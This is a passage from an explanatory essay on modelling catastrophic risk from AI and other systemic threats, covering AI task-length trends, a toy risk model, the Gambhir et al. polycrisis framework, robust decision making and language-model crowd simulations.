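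A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI improved as fast on real work as on the benchmark, it would reach the same level 18 months later, so the gap would only delay AI's effects. Naam argues that AI is improving more slowly on real work and that the gap is growing, but his comparison uses a high success rate. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of these research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Both claims can be true if the agents now complete many longer tasks but still fail too often on short ones to meet his standard.

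Past progress may also affect future progress. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that, by October 2026, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae, METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate. If it is right, AI development contains a reinforcing loop. The speed s in the illustration is then partly a result of earlier AI, and a government that wanted to hold s at 1 would have to continually counteract the loop.

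None of these figures measures risk. Estimating the danger a from task length requires an assumption about how a depends on task length, and this assumption matters as much as the growth rate. If a grew in proportion to task length, 48-fold growth would raise it from 0.2% to nearly 10% a year, and 5,000-fold growth would raise it to 1,000%, which is impossible. If each doubling of task length added 0.05 percentage points instead, a would be 0.48% after the slower growth and 0.82% after the faster. The projected task lengths differ by a factor of about 100, but the resulting values of a would differ by a factor of less than 2. The ability to do longer tasks could also increase k, since an AI system that can do a year's research might find a vaccine as well as a weapon.

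### A framework built from two food and energy crises

One response to so many unknowns is to stop expecting a single model to provide the answer. In *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis*, Gambhir, Albert and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure in which simulation is only one of seven steps. They derived it by asking what an analyst would have needed to consider before two past crises.

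Before the 2008 crisis, oil prices surged as demand for energy rose and mature oil fields declined. This made fertiliser and farm energy more expensive and encouraged farmers to grow crops for biofuel instead of food. Drought in Australia reduced harvests, and export restrictions and financial speculation pushed food prices up further. In 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted energy and grain supplies that were already strained after the pandemic. Energy, including the energy used to make fertiliser and pesticides, can account for 40–50% of the variable cost of growing crops in rich countries, so the rises in energy and food prices reinforced each other. Over 60 million more people were in a food crisis in 2022 than in 2021.

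Gambhir and colleagues then apply the same steps to a possible future problem, the spread of AI through the energy sector as the climate warms.

| Step | In the food and energy crises | In the example of AI and energy |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the systems, including who holds power and who is vulnerable | Large grain and energy companies, people in importing countries | Who controls AI, who could lose work |
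| Map the connections | Gas prices affect food through fertiliser | AI may speed up clean technology, but also use more energy and help find fossil fuels |
| Identify responses | Local grain stores, agreements on emergency supplies | Rules for AI, plans for cutting emissions |
| Assess the responses' trade-offs and weak points | New gas ports prolong dependence on gas | A political backlash, or less cooperation between countries |
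| Develop storylines | Crises with and without the responses | Responsible AI compared with unregulated AI |
| Simulate the risks | Models of shocks spreading through trade | Energy and climate models combined with expert judgement about AI |
| Act, monitor and adapt | Track dependence on imports | Revise the analysis as the uses of AI change |

The team adds seven practices that apply throughout, such as including the people at risk, stating uncertainty openly, and asking a "red team" to attack the assumptions. Analysts can do the steps in another order and return to any of them.

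They do not rely on one large model because formal models can fail even with perfect data. They call it the *hawkmoth effect* when this happens because a model's structure is slightly wrong, for example because it omits a process that is negligible today and dominant later. The better-known butterfly effect comes from small errors in the starting data. AI could easily cause a hawkmoth effect. A model of the events of 2000–2012 would have fitted them almost as well without AI, but that would not show that it is safe to leave AI out now.

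The two crises also show that better information is not enough on its own. Major organisations, including the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, did not foresee the price rises of 2008 even a year earlier. Afterwards, governments and aid agencies improved their data and monitoring but did not build enough lasting resilience. Humanitarian funding for food rose from $3.5 billion in 2008 to about $12 billion in 2022. But appeals grew faster, from roughly $4 billion to $20 billion, so the share that donors met fell from 92% to 61%.

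Gambhir and colleagues show that their framework would have captured most of the important factors in both crises, but they built it from those crises, so this is calibration and a weak test. Of the nine frameworks they compare, only their own fully meets all eleven requirements, but they chose the requirements, so the comparison mostly shows what they consider important.

A trial in Ghana's Volta River basin is more informative. Farmers, fishers, officials and others mapped how drought, floods, pollution, debt and food prices affect one another. They found that existing measures, such as seed subsidies, dealt with individual symptoms and were too small for the problem. The participants also lacked the data to measure how the risks interact. The mapping worked without a simulation but did not supply that data, and applying the framework in full can take months or years. When time is short,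 Gambhir and colleagues recommend using it at least as a checklist.

### Robust decision making

The fourth step borrows from methods for deciding under deep uncertainty. *Robust decision making* looks for a choice that does acceptably well across many possible futures, without first agreeing on how likely each future is. Gambhir and colleagues list its five steps:

1. Frame the decision.
2. Evaluate each strategy across many futures.
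3. Find the conditions in which a strategy fails.
4. Compare the trade-offs.
5. Look for new futures and better strategies, then repeat.

In the pace illustration, for example, suppose a government accepts a total yearly risk of up to 0.55% but doesn't know whether c is 0.1 or 0.4. The present pace and a faster one both exceed this limit if c is 0.4. Half the present pace stays within it in both cases, though it is the worst of the three if c is 0.1.

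The fifth step prompts the government to look for something better. It might keep the present pace and require safeguards that halve c.

| Strategy | Total risk if c = 0.1 | Total risk if c = 0.4 | Acceptable in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present pace | 0.475% | 0.55% | Yes |
| Present pace | 0.450% | 0.60% | No |
| One and a half times the present pace | 0.425% | 0.65% | No |
| Present pace with safeguards | 0.425% | 0.50% | Yes |

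The safeguards match or beat every other strategy in both futures, but that result depends on whether they work and how much they reduce AI's benefits. If the safeguards also made AI less useful, so that k fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the total would be 0.475% or 0.55%, the same as at half the present pace. If they did nothing, the strategy would be no better than the present pace and would fail when c is 0.4. Researchers have a better chance of determining the safeguards' effects than of estimating the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

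A weakness of this method is that someone has to choose the futures. Suppose the government compares only the three paces and prefers the one whose largest shortfall from the best choice is smallest. With c at 0.1 or 0.4, half the present pace falls short by at most 0.05 percentage points, and neither of the other paces does better. Adding a future in which c is zero doubles that largest shortfall to 0.10 points, and half the present pace becomes tied for worst. A future can therefore affect the result even if nobody has said how likely it is. The limit of 0.55% is also a value judgement that no model can make. Robust decision making still requires these choices, but it lets other people see and dispute them.

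### Simulating people with language models

Language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can add some of the human behaviour that most of the simulations lack. In an agent-based model, a language model can replace the fixed rules of behaviour. It takes a description of each agent's situation and generates the agent's action.

*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) used this method to simulate the evacuation of a university graduation ceremony. Its 12,278 agents each have a personality, a group of companions and a limited view of what is happening nearby. When something changes, such as a new announcement, the language model chooses the agent's destination, gives a reason and may write a message to the agent's group. A separate program with fixed rules calculates how the agents move and how the danger spreads. Users can change the announcement, close an exit or move a member of staff,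 then compare the results.

Five emergency planners tried the system on three disasters. They used it more to explore alternatives than to test a finished plan. When agents behaved unexpectedly, the planners looked up the reasons given and reconsidered their own assumptions. They also found weaknesses in their planning that they had missed.

This is useful, but it is not evidence that a real crowd would behave like the simulated one. An explanation that a language model generates for an agent may sound convincing and still differ from anything a frightened person would think. The large number of agents does not help much, because the same language model generates all their decisions. If it is wrong about how people read a warning, thousands of agents will make the same mistake at once. Li and colleagues describe the system as a shared environment for reasoning, not a tool for prediction,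 and have not tested it beyond this one setting.

Global risks would be much harder to simulate in this way. The ceremony has a known map, a known number of people and a few exits, and planners can hold a drill to check some of the simulated behaviour. They cannot hold a drill for a race between several governments to build advanced AI. A simulation with agents playing ministers, company directors and military officers could still help officials notice that two emergency plans depend on the same laboratory, or that nobody has the authority to stop a system. They could then check those points in the real plans. But if 70% of the runs ended in war, that figure would describe how the language model behaved under its instructions, and officials should not use it as the probability of war.

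### Which uses survive

The simulations can help find shared vulnerabilities. If a hospital system, a power grid and a food supply all depend on the same fuel, a fuel shortage is dangerous whatever causes it. A government can act on this without knowing whether war, a cyberattack or a solar storm is more likely. Researchers at IIASA, an international institute for systems analysis, give universal health coverage as an example of a measure with several benefits, because it treats many diseases, helps people cope with heat and keeps workers productive, but they acknowledge that evidence for such combined benefits is still sparse. Spare capacity costs money every year, so justifying any particular reserve still requires local figures.

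Officials can also use the models to test whether a plan would still work in a given scenario, without estimating how likely that scenario is. For example, a plan to pause the training of AI systems after a serious accident might depend on inspectors, communications between rival governments and a working power grid. Officials could remove each of these in turn, then two at a time. A failure that appears only when two are missing would be a compounding risk in the plan itself.

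Writing a model also exposes assumptions. Two advisers who argue about whether AI should advance faster may find that they disagree only about c, or that one means yearly risk and the other means total risk over a century. They can then say in advance which measurements would change their minds.

The models do not support single probability estimates. In the tipping model, the chance of a cascade ranged from 5% to 39% depending on the limit the modellers set on a number that nobody has measured, and that model has better physical evidence than any model of AI could have at present. A single figure for the chance that AI and other risks together cause a catastrophe would depend on a similar choice, which readers could not see from the figure.

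Precise rankings of interventions fail for the same reason. At the present pace in the illustration, a programme that cut AI's own risk by a quarter would lower the total by 0.05 percentage points. A programme that halved c would lower it by 0.025 points if c is 0.1 and by 0.10 points if c is 0.4. Which programme is better therefore depends on c, which the data cannot yet determine, so a model's ranking of the two would only reflect the value its author chose for c.
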